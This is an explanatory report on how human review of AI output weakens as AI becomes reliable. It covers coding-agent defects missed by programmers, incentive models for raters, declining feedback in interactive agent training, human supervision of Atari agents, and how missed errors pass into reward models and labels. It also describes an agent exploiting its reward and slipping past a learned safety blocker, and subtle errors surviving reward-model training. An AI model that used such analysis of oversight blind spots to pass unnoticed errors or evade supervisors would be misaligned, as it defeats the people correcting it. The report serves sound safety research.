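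| How far the programmer got with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible fault, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 6 of the 43 failures, the programmer did nothing beyond the compulsory tests, which is the plainest form of complacency. In another 23, the programmer made general checks, which are harder to classify. Some programmers asked the agent to check its own code, which could mean that they trusted its judgement or that they wanted to save effort. In the other 14, the programmer looked for a specific fault and still failed. Skill mattered, since beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed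 57%.

The agent's code was wrong in two out of three tasks, so rarity can't explain these failures. The programmers may have learned to trust coding agents before the study began. Some also saw little reason to be thorough, and one said the tasks felt low stakes.

In 34 of the 43 cases where programmers failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings were about as high when they succeeded.

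A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed a silent defect 12 times out of 24 when it came right after a task with failing tests, but only once out of 11 when one correct solution came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

Programmers fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first group of three tasks and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of the first. They checked beyond the compulsory tests in about nine tasks out of ten both times, but they recognised the defect more often in the second group. Practice could account for some of the improvement.

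### The cost of paying people to check

An employer could try to counter complacency by paying reviewers for accurate results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) both summarise their argument.

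1. AI rarely fails, but its failures are unpredictable and expensive, so an organisation wants a person to review its work.
2. Reviewing takes effort, and the organisation can't see how much effort the person makes.
3. The organisation therefore pays for results, such as the number of correct outputs.
4. Effort changes the result only when the AI has made an error. The rarer errors become, the less a careful reviewer gains over one who approves everything.
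5. To keep reviewers careful, the organisation has to pay more for each correct result as errors become rarer.

Eventually the reviewer costs more than the failures would. The organisation may then do without a reviewer, delay adopting the AI, or pick a less reliable AI that keeps people alert, even if a better AI with an attentive reviewer would give the best results.

A simple example shows how quickly the cost rises. A rater earns R for every correct output. The rater corrects an AI error with probability e, and making that much effort costs them e²/2. An output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the rater misses it, so the rater's expected gain from each output is

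R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

A little more effort increases the rater's expected pay at a rate of pR and the cost of effort at a rate of e. The rater does best when these rates are equal, at e = pR. An employer who wants the rater to catch half of all errors (e = 0.5) has to set R at 0.5/p.

| Error rate p | Pay per correct output, R | Average pay if the rater reads nothing | Average pay if the rater catches half of errors |
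|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 49.50 | 49.75 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 499.50 | 499.75 |

At every error rate, the rater earns an extra 0.25 by making an effort, which costs them 0.125. They receive the rest of the money whether or not they read the outputs.

Yin and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs. To keep effort above any fixed level, the payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p. They extend the result to any payment rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for a high average score, spot checks and pay for agreeing with other raters. The required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the guaranteed growth is much slower. For raters who are indifferent to risk, it follows the logarithm of 1/p, which only triples when p falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

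Both theorems assume that pay can't be negative, and an employer who could impose fines would avoid the problem. In the example, a wage of 0.375 per output and a fine of 0.5/p for each error the rater missed would lead the rater to choose e = 0.5 at any error rate. After fines, the employer would pay an average of 0.125 per output, just enough to compensate the rater for the effort. But at p = 0.001 the fine would be 500, or the wages for more than 1,300 outputs, and few people would accept a job with that risk.

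The proof of the general theorem also requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate p can pay less by adjusting the rule to it. Suppose p is 0.001 and the employer pays 824 for each batch of 1,000 outputs that turns out to contain no errors, and nothing for other batches. The rater again does best by choosing e = 0.5. They then have a 61% chance of earning the 824 for each batch, so the employer pays about 0.50 per output on average instead of 500.

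This scheme has serious practical problems. The employer would need to check whether all 1,000 outputs were correct, which is what it hired the rater to do, and a rater who worked exactly as hard as intended would earn nothing for 39% of batches. Still, the scheme shows that the general theorem rules out less than it seems to. The 1/p result for ordinary pay per correct output holds even if the rule changes with the error rate.

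Another assumption, that raters care only about money and effort, did not hold for Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Those with the perfect tool could have earned the largest bonus by copying its answers, yet they spent almost 19 seconds on each application and often overruled the tool.

Professional pride and a sense of duty could keep people checking reliable AI if those people value the checking itself and not just the errors they find. A rater who values careful reading for its own sake gets that satisfaction even when the output turns out to be correct. If a rater instead gets satisfaction worth v from each correct output, the best level of effort becomes p(R + v), which still shrinks towards zero as errors become rarer. Knowledge at Wharton says that professional norms alone are not enough, but its summary gives no evidence for this.

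The cost also falls if raters can tell where errors are likely. Suppose the overall error rate p is 0.001, but all the errors occur in a tenth of the outputs, and the rater knows which tenth. The error rate in that tenth is 0.01, so the employer needs to pay 50 per correct output instead of 500, and only for those outputs. This fits Bastani and Cachon's advice to prefer an AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses over one that is equally reliable at everything.

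The theorems would not apply if employers paid for effort directly, but effort is difficult to measure. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of 71 tasks, but most of them failed to fix the defect. An employer who paid for extra tests would probably get more general checks. Yin and colleagues suggest planting known errors instead, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

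### When checking less makes sense

Checking less is often the right decision when AI is reliable. Suppose a check costs $1 of the reviewer's time and finds 80% of errors, and each error that gets through does $100 of damage. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the average check prevents $8 of damage. If 1% are wrong, it prevents only $0.80, and the reviewer's time is better spent on something else. At an error rate of 1.25%, a check prevents exactly as much damage as it costs.

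If an error would do $10,000 of damage, however, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below 0.0125%. A reviewer therefore needs to know how much damage a particular output could do. Permission requests make this difficult because a command that lists files and one that deletes a database can appear in the same kind of box, so the reviewer can't tell which requests are worth checking without reading them.

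The reviewer may also bear only a small part of the damage. If a reviewer bears 1% of a $10,000 loss and their employer or its customers bear the rest, the error costs the reviewer $100. The reviewer will stop checking when the error rate drops below 1.25%, although people as a group would be better off if the checks continued until it reached 0.0125%. Between those two rates, skipping the check is rational for the reviewer but leaves others to pay for most of the damage. This conflict of interest is smallest when someone uses an agent on their own files.

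The gap widens when a developer will use the reviewer's verdict as training data to improve the AI, because the check then has some value even if the output is correct. Suppose each careful verdict is worth $0.50 to the developer. At an error rate of 1%, a check that costs $1 prevents an average of $0.80 in damage and provides $0.50 in better data, for a total benefit of $1.30. But a reviewer who receives none of the $0.50 has no reason to make the check, since the remaining $0.80 is less than the cost.

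Skipping checks can also make later checks less effective. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automation turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in. One interviewee said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. This loss of skill lowers q in the calculation, which makes checking look even less worthwhile.

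The calculation also depends on knowing the error rate, and a short run of good results gives little information about rare errors. Someone who carefully checks 100 outputs and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.0125%, they would have to check about 24,000 outputs without finding an error. Few reviewers will have that much evidence, and those who stop checking won't notice if an update to the AI makes errors more common.

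## Falling feedback while an agent learns

In live training, a person watches an agent act and gives feedback that changes its behaviour within minutes. Trainers usually give a lot of feedback at the start and much less later. They may be getting bored, like the reviewers who stop checking a reliable AI. But the agent is also improving, and someone who has taught it a move has less reason to keep praising it.

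### TAMER and the fall in feedback

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Knox and Stone (2009) presented it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* as a way for people who can't program to teach an agent. In the experiments described here, the agent usually plays the video game Tetris.

1. The agent places a falling piece. The trainer presses one key to reward the placement or another to punish it, and can press several times for emphasis.
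2. The agent compares this feedback with the feedback it had predicted, and adjusts its prediction formula to reduce the error.
3. When the next piece appears, the agent predicts the trainer's feedback for every possible placement and chooses the one with the highest prediction.

The agent never uses the game's score, so everything it learns about good play comes from the trainer. If the trainer presses nothing, the program skips step 2. Knox and Stone designed it this way because the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have left satisfied with the agent.

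*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in several TAMER studies gave copious feedback early in training and very little later, and suggests that people get tired of pressing keys. Some trainers also leave. In a 2013 experiment described below, everyone using the ordinary TAMER display had stopped by about 2,800 placements. A group's total feedback can therefore fall both because people press keys less often and because some have left.

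### Boredom or teaching strategy

Knox and Stone guessed that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) added that trainers accept any behaviour they consider good enough. They may accept more kinds of behaviour when bored, and fewer when the agent does better than they expected. Boredom and rising standards would both reduce praise, but a bored trainer would let more faults pass, while a demanding one would punish faults they used to accept.

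*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the agent usually behaves. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For the first two rounds, some participants saw a dog that walked straight across the green squares, some saw one that avoided them but took a detour, and others saw one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

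| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Mean rating of its first step in the third round | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had previously done worse and to punish it otherwise. The difference between the other two groups was not statistically significant.

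MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function, a standard tool in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

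Suppose a good move is worth 10 and a bad move is worth 0. If the agent makes the good move 20% of the time, its usual behaviour is worth 2 on average. The good move then has an advantage of 8 and the bad move an advantage of −2.

| How often the agent makes the good move | Feedback for the good move | Feedback for the bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +8 | −2 |
| 50% | +5 | −5 |
| 90% | +1 | −9 |
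| 99% | +0.1 | −9.9 |

In a strategy that MacGlashan and colleagues call diminishing returns, trainers praise an agent less as it learns. This saves them effort and lets training end gradually. But the strategy's formula also makes criticism of a bad move stronger as the move becomes rarer. A trainer who follows this strategy should go quiet after good moves but still react sharply to a mistake, whereas an inattentive trainer would go quiet after both. Researchers could tell the two apart by having a well-trained agent make occasional deliberate mistakes.

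The dog experiment can't show why feedback falls, because participants had to rate every step and trained for only three rounds. The advantage function also doesn't fully match their ratings. A dog that always takes the detour does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so the function predicts a rating of zero. Participants gave this dog the lowest average rating of the three dogs. They may have compared the detour with the best route, or lost patience with a dog that ignored their feedback.

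In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) told 27 students that a Tetris agent was learning from their feedback, and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of an agent. If trainers give less feedback because they think the agent has learned what they were teaching, the critics should have had no such reason to cut back. Yet the two groups gave feedback about equally often over 720 placements, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by more than four to one. This is evidence against the idea that trainers cut back as a deliberate teaching strategy, although the critics also believed they were watching an agent learn and could have raised their standards as it improved.

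In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues made some agents play worse whenever their trainers' feedback dropped. Across all 79 trainers, this didn't reliably increase feedback. Feedback seemed to increase among trainers whose agents learned to play reasonably well, but the evidence was weak (p < 0.1). Even a clear increase would have fitted both explanations, because worse play gives attentive trainers more to criticise and bored trainers a reason to pay attention again. In the full group, agents that always chose the move they predicted was best eventually played better than those made to play worse at times.

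The wording of the instructions may also have affected how much feedback students gave. In the earlier experiment, Knox and colleagues asked students to press a key when the agent made a good or bad move. This time they asked students to press a key if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent, and the comparable group gave less feedback. Some trainers may give less feedback because they don't think anyone expects it.

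### How algorithms treat silence

An algorithm that learns from live feedback needs a rule for moments when the trainer gives none. It can treat the trainer as absent and learn nothing, count the silence as a neutral rating, or count it as approval.

Suppose an agent predicts feedback of 0.8 for a good move, which its trainer praised earlier, and 0.3 for the alternative. The trainer is now satisfied and says nothing. In another situation, the agent predicts 0.4 for a bad move and 0.3 for the alternative, and the trainer says nothing because they are looking at their phone. The agent makes its preferred move up to ten times in each situation. After each silence, the neutral rule moves its prediction for that move a tenth of the way towards 0, and the approval rule moves it a tenth of the way towards 1.

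| How the algorithm treats silence | Good move, satisfied trainer | Bad move, distracted trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Stays at 0.80, so the agent keeps the move | Stays at 0.40, so the agent keeps the move |
| Neutral | Falls to 0.28 after ten moves, so the agent drops it | Falls to 0.29 after three moves, so the agent drops it |
| Approving | Rises to 0.93, so the agent keeps the move | Rises to 0.79, so the agent keeps the move |

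None of the rules handles both situations correctly. The neutral rule makes the agent forget a good move that its trainer no longer praises, and the approval rule makes it more likely to repeat a mistake that nobody saw. TAMER avoids both problems by learning nothing from silence, but the agent then keeps making the mistake.

Even weak praise can make a TAMER agent unlearn a behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot with many quick rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it moved forward. TAMER had treated that reward as a new, lower rating for staying still, so its predicted rating for staying still fell below the one for moving.

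The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than usual. Any praise makes the action more likely, any criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A trainer can therefore stop praising a good move without making the agent forget it. A robot using COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. However, the trainer was a member of the research team who deliberately gave less feedback as the robot improved, so the result doesn't show how well COACH would work with ordinary users.

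COACH still can't learn from a mistake that the trainer doesn't notice. The lost feedback matters especially late in training, because under the advantage function, a mistake by a usually reliable agent should get the strongest criticism.

An agent can also learn what each trainer's silence means. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm by Loftin and colleagues that does this, and report that it learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a numerical reward. Suppose a trainer praises 20% of good moves and criticises 80% of bad ones. Silence then follows 80% of good moves and 20% of bad ones, so it is four times as likely after a good move. If the agent repeats a move three times and the trainer says nothing each time, that silence is 64 times as likely if the move is good than if it is bad.

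This inference becomes unreliable if the trainer's attention declines. If the same trainer looks away half the time, silence follows 90% of good moves and 60% of bad ones. Three silences then favour the move being good by only about 3.4 to 1. An algorithm that still relied on the trainer's earlier habits would be far too confident that the agent was behaving well. The evidence would be even weaker if the trainer looked away for long stretches, because all three silences could come from the same lapse.

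### Displaying uncertainty and performance

*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested whether giving trainers more information would keep them involved. The researchers recruited 70 people online and analysed data from 51. Participants could train a Tetris agent as often as they liked for seven days, using one of three displays.

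The control group saw the ordinary TAMER display. A second group also saw a bar chart of the number of lines the agent had cleared in each game. The third group saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about each placement. The program measured uncertainty by how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback. Trainers could therefore lower the bars by giving any feedback, accurate or not.

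| Display | Trainers | Feedback compared with control | Placements during training compared with control | Lines the agent cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16 | – | – | 927 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 274% more | 645 |
| Performance | 16 | 165% more | 565% more | 1,242 |

Both extra displays significantly increased the amount of feedback, and feedback fell much more slowly in the uncertainty group than in the other two groups. Neither display group's final scores differed statistically significantly from the control group's (p = 0.24 for uncertainty and 0.27 for performance).

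The performance group gave more feedback in total because its members trained for much longer. Dividing the group averages suggests that this group gave about 60% less feedback per placement than the control group, while the uncertainty group gave about 30% more. The agents with the highest average score came from the group that gave feedback least often, so a falling rate of feedback doesn't have to mean that training is going badly.

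Li and colleagues explain the scores with the management saying "you get what you measure". They think people who saw the agent's score tried to improve its play, while people who saw its uncertainty tried to reduce it. The uncertainty group gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many where the pieces formed a hump in the middle. Li and colleagues thought feedback on those boards was unlikely to help the agent learn. Within that group, trainers who gave more focused feedback had better agents.

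Li, Whiteson and colleagues tested this explanation with a simulation in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015). They added random rewards or punishments to the control group's feedback, for some of the placements that had drawn no response. When they did this for 25% of those placements, the resulting agents' final scores were close to the uncertainty group's. This shows that careless key presses could have lowered the scores, but not that trainers pressed keys carelessly.

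More empathetic trainers in the uncertainty group also tended to have worse agents, perhaps because they pressed keys to help an agent that seemed confused. But this was one of 24 correlations calculated, so it could easily be a fluke.

The agent in this experiment always displayed its uncertainty and never asked for help, so the results provide little evidence about algorithms that ask a person for help only when uncertain.

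Researchers have since looked for feedback that people find easier to give. In a 2020 study, Li and colleagues had 561 museum visitors train an agent to play a version of Super Mario, and filmed their faces. They built a model to predict from a trainer's expression whether the trainer was rewarding or punishing the agent. In simulations, agents could learn from these predictions alone. But the model learned from moments when trainers were pressing keys, so it isn't clear that it would work on someone who had stopped pressing them.

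People may also stay engaged for longer if they can tell the agent what to do. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), ten people rated an agent's last action and another ten suggested its next one. The people who made suggestions helped for longer, gave more advice per attempt and were more accurate. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It may also depend on the task, because a trainer can often recognise a bad action without knowing a better one.

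### Running out of catastrophes to label

Even a tireless supervisor gives less corrective feedback when the agent makes fewer mistakes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) worked out how much human time supervision could take. They wanted an agent to learn Atari games without ever causing a catastrophe, which they defined separately for each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Road Runner, it was dying on the first level.

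In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent attempted a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then used the person's decisions to train a second program, the Blocker, which took over. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without supervision to 0.0001.

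They estimated the human time needed, C, with this formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. If p is the share of observations that are catastrophic, ρ is 1/p. The human time needed therefore grows as catastrophes become rarer, as did the pay needed to keep raters careful in the previous section.

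In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, 1 in 166 observations was catastrophic, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophic examples, which works out to about 4.4 hours of watching. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate fell to only about 1 in 100,000 observations. If catastrophes had been that rare from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts. A 4.4-hour session would have contained only 0.2 catastrophes on average, so most sessions would have contained none.

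An agent that learns quickly can therefore make it harder to train the program that supervises it. Supervision also can't safely end when examples become rare. The Pong agent kept attempting about one catastrophe per 100,000 frames after it had mastered the game. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which further training erases what a model has already learned. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its preferred action.

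The formula assumes that the supervisor catches every catastrophe, so this shortage of examples would occur even with perfect detection. Saunders and colleagues didn't measure whether attention declined, and their supervisors were two members of the research team, who had good reason to concentrate. If a supervisor missed half the catastrophes, collecting 120 correct examples would take about 220 days instead of 110, and the missed catastrophes would enter the training data as safe actions. Research on the prevalence effect suggests that people would miss a larger share as catastrophes became rarer, so the shortage of examples and the missed catastrophes could make each other worse.

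One way to reduce the human effort is to collect examples early, while the agent still fails often. This worked well in Pong, where a Blocker trained on one agent's mistakes also stopped other agents, including one trained to seek out catastrophes. But early examples may not cover the mistakes an agent makes later. In Road Runner, an early version of the Blocker worked at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to earn more points by waiting in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker didn't detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

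Saunders and colleagues then reviewed the 20,000 frames they had used to train that Blocker and found labelling mistakes. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The mistakes may have come from lapses of attention, slow reactions or ambiguous frames.

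## What missed errors do to training data and trained models

Labels can become more accurate while containing less information about what an AI gets wrong. In the earlier example, a rater judges 10,000 outputs before the developer improves the AI and 10,000 afterwards, and the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. Suppose the rater catches 80% of the errors in the first batch but only 40% in the second, and rejects 1% of the correct outputs in both. The last column of the table shows the results for someone who approves the second batch without reading it.

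| | First batch | Second batch | Second batch, all approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected | 800 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong, accepted | 200 | 60 | 100 |
| Correct, rejected | 90 | 99 | 0 |
| Rejections that are right | 90% | 29% | – |
| Labels that are accurate | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.0% |

The share of rejections that are right falls from 90% (800 of 890) in the first batch to 29% (40 of 139) in the second. Most of this fall would have happened even if the rater had still caught 80% of the errors, since only 45% of rejections (80 of 179) would then have been right. The rater's extra misses account for the remaining drop from 45% to 29%.

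Label accuracy still rises because it gives every output equal weight. In the second batch, the rater's 99 false alarms lower accuracy more than the 40 catches raise it. A developer who ranked raters by accuracy would put the one who reads nothing at the top. A better measure is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted. This average falls from 89.5% to 69.5% between the batches, and it is 50% for the rater who reads nothing.

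Agreement between raters can hide misses too. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of two people who label 100 posts, one of which is hate speech. One person finds it and the other labels every post harmless, so they agree on 99% of the posts. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0, because two people who use one label this often would be expected to agree on 99% of posts by chance. The version of kappa that Abdulmumin and colleagues used for their tweets assumes that every label is equally likely by chance. With two labels, it would give the same pair a score of 0.98.

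### What a reward model learns from misses

Suppose the developer trains a reward model on the second batch to predict whether the rater will accept an output. If the misses are random and the reward model can recognise the errors, it will predict a 60% chance of acceptance for wrong outputs and 99% for correct ones. Wrong outputs still score lower, so training on these scores discourages errors. But if the developer uses the reward model to block only outputs with less than a 50% chance of acceptance, every error gets through. If the rater had caught 80% of errors, the same filter would have blocked them all.

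Misses are unlikely to be random, though. Suppose half the errors are blatant and half are subtle, and the rater rejects 79% of the blatant errors but only 1% of the subtle ones, the same rate as for correct outputs. Overall detection is still 40%, but nothing in the labels would lead the reward model to score a subtle error below a correct answer. Training on its scores might remove the blatant errors and leave the subtle ones. The next 10,000 outputs would then contain 50 errors, and the rater would reject about 100 outputs, of which only one in 200 would be an actual error.

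False alarms also do more harm when errors are rare. If the 99 correct outputs that the rater rejected have something in common, such as an unusual but valid method, the reward model is trained on more than twice as many rejections of that method as of real errors.

### Majority votes on blood cells

Developers often ask several raters to judge each item and use the majority verdict, hoping that mistakes will cancel out. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this on rare targets by reanalysing two earlier experiments. Students judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous cells. In one experiment, 39 students worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of images showed blasts. In the other, 57 students started with two balanced blocks, then some saw 10% blasts and the others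 90%. Students in both experiments knew the percentage before each block and got no feedback after the practice rounds.

At 10% prevalence, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. Epping and colleagues then picked seven judgements of each image at random and took the majority label. These crowds generally made fewer errors than individuals, but at 10% prevalence they missed more blasts, and larger crowds missed more than smaller ones. At 90% prevalence, the same happened with false alarms.

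Suppose each person recognises a blast with probability q, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three recognise it or if exactly two do, which has a probability of

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

With q = 0.489, this comes to 0.484, so a crowd of three misses 51.6% of blasts, and a crowd of seven misses 52.4%. If individuals missed only 40% of blasts, a crowd of seven would miss 29%. Extra votes therefore lower the miss rate when individuals miss less than half of the targets and raise it when they miss more.

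Real images also vary in difficulty. If people recognise half the blasts 80% of the time and the other half 18% of the time, a majority vote of seven people would catch about 97% of the easier blasts and 2% of the harder ones. The overall miss rate would fall only from 51% to 50.5%, but nearly all the harder blasts would enter the training data labelled as harmless cells. The majority label also discards the votes of the few people who recognised those blasts.

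The students may have been judging sensibly. In the detection model described earlier, a rater with d′ = 2 who wants to be right as often as possible misses 54% of targets at 10% prevalence and raises false alarms on 1.8% of other items. A majority of seven such raters would miss 59%. If the developer instead counted an item as a target whenever at least two of the seven flagged it, the crowd would miss 9%, with false alarms on 0.6% of other items. This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes independent mistakes, but it suggests that requiring a majority can discard much of the information in cautious raters' judgments.

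### Gold items and recalibration

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were gold items, which have known answers. Participants saw the correct answer after each gold item and were ranked on the leaderboard by their results on these items. Blasts appeared in 20% of the other images in every condition. The researchers set the share of blasts among the gold items at either 20% or 50%, and asked some participants for a yes or no and others for a probability.

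When half of the gold items were blasts, people missed fewer blasts in the other images but raised more false alarms, whichever way they answered. Crowd labels that combined nine judgements per image showed the same pattern. This fits the finding that bursts of frequent targets help baggage searchers.

Besides changing the feedback, the balanced gold items raised the share of blasts among all the images people saw from 20% to 30%. They also changed what it took to win, since people lose more points for missing blasts when half the scored images are blasts. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes, although a developer who only wants fewer misses may not need to.

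Asking for probabilities barely changed how many blasts individuals missed, but it improved the crowds' answers. If two people put the chance of a blast at 45% and a third puts it at 80%, the majority vote is no, but the average is 57%, so averaging changes the crowd's answer to yes.

The researchers then tried to correct the probabilities. They used the gold items to fit a formula that converts a stated probability p into a corrected one, f:

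ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

A positive β raises all the probabilities, and an α above 1 pushes them further from 50%. With α = 3 and β = 2.96, for example, 35% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 3%. The researchers fitted the formula to each person's answers, and then again to the averages of nine corrected answers.

| Labels, with 20% blasts among gold items | Blasts missed by individuals | Blasts missed by crowds of nine |
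|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probabilities | 35–40% | Well below 28% |
| Probabilities, corrected for each person | About 60% | About 55% |
| Probabilities, corrected for each person and then for the crowd | – | About 9% |

Correcting each person's answers led to far more missed blasts, but cut false alarms from 10–15% to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person saw too few gold items for a stable correction, and that the method can overcorrect when targets are rare. But even a perfect correction could have increased misses. If 35% of the images that look a certain way to someone are blasts, the correct answer for each of those images is a 35% probability. A 50% cutoff would then label all of them as non-blasts, including the 35% that are blasts.

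The crowd's average needs a second correction because nine people who each say 35% provide more evidence than one. Only 20% of the images were blasts, so an answer of 35% means the person saw some sign of one. If the nine had judged independently, their combined evidence would put the probability above 99%, yet their average is still 35%. People who look at the same ambiguous cell tend to share the same doubts, so the right probability is somewhere between those two figures. In an example dataset, about 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second correction moved many of these above 50%. It also raised the crowds' false alarm rate, but only to about 3%.

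Epping and colleagues trained neural networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images. The networks largely reproduced the pattern of errors in their labels. Those trained on the yes-or-no labels in the table missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missing from the labels. For 20% gold items, the networks trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest blasts. All the networks were worse calibrated than the labels they learned from. This is direct evidence that people's misses pass into a trained model, although classifying blood cells is much simpler than judging an essay or a program.

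Even with labels this good, most rejections would be wrong when errors are rare. If raters of AI output missed 9% of errors and raised false alarms on 3% of correct outputs, then on 10,000 outputs with 100 errors they would reject 388, and only 91 of those would be actual errors. Someone would need to recheck the rejections before using them for training, but that is far less work than rechecking all 10,000 outputs.

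### Comparisons under limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley–Terry model of how raters choose between two answers. Xing's model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other:

log-odds of preferring A to B = η + β(R(A) − R(B))

R is the value the rater would give an answer after careful thought. The attention multiplier β measures how strongly the difference in value affects the choice, and η covers other influences, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. If β is 0, the choice contains no information about which answer is better.

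Raters may therefore split evenly because two answers are equally good or because a large difference between them is hard to notice. An ordinary reward model gives both answers the same score in either case. This is a serious safety problem because a subtly misleading answer may be much worse than the alternative and still get half the votes.

A uniform loss of attention does less harm than one that varies between pairs. If β halves for every pair, all the reward differences halve, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. Suppose instead that attention varies, and that the true values of three answers are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The flaw in C is easy to notice next to B, perhaps because B gives a different figure at the same point, but easy to miss next to A. The table applies an example of Xing's with η = 0 and the same number of votes on each pair.

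| Pair | True difference | Attention, β | Log-odds | Raters who choose the better answer | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

No set of rewards can match these votes. A's reward would have to be 0.4 above B's and B's 2.0 above C's, which would put A 2.4 above C, but the votes put A only 0.4 above C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0. It ranks B first, even though most raters preferred A to B and the better answer won every pair.

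More votes of the same kind wouldn't fix this ranking, because it already comes from the best fit to an unlimited number of votes. Low attention also makes each vote less informative. When attention is low, the information a vote gives about the difference in value is proportional to β², so halving attention quadruples the number of votes a developer needs. If two answers differ in value by 1, a developer would need at least 81 votes at β = 0.2, and at least 324 at β = 0.1, to tell which is better with a 5% chance of error.

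Developers can't tell from votes alone how attentive raters were. Xing proves that any set of rewards can fit any set of votes if attention and the other influences on votes can take any values. Developers would need another measurement, such as how long each choice took.

Xing illustrates this with 31,854 choices by 25 people, who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The link between the true difference and people's choices was also up to six times as strong for some people as for others. Response times may be harder to interpret for AI output, because a quick choice could come from an obvious difference or from a rater who didn't read the answers.

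### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

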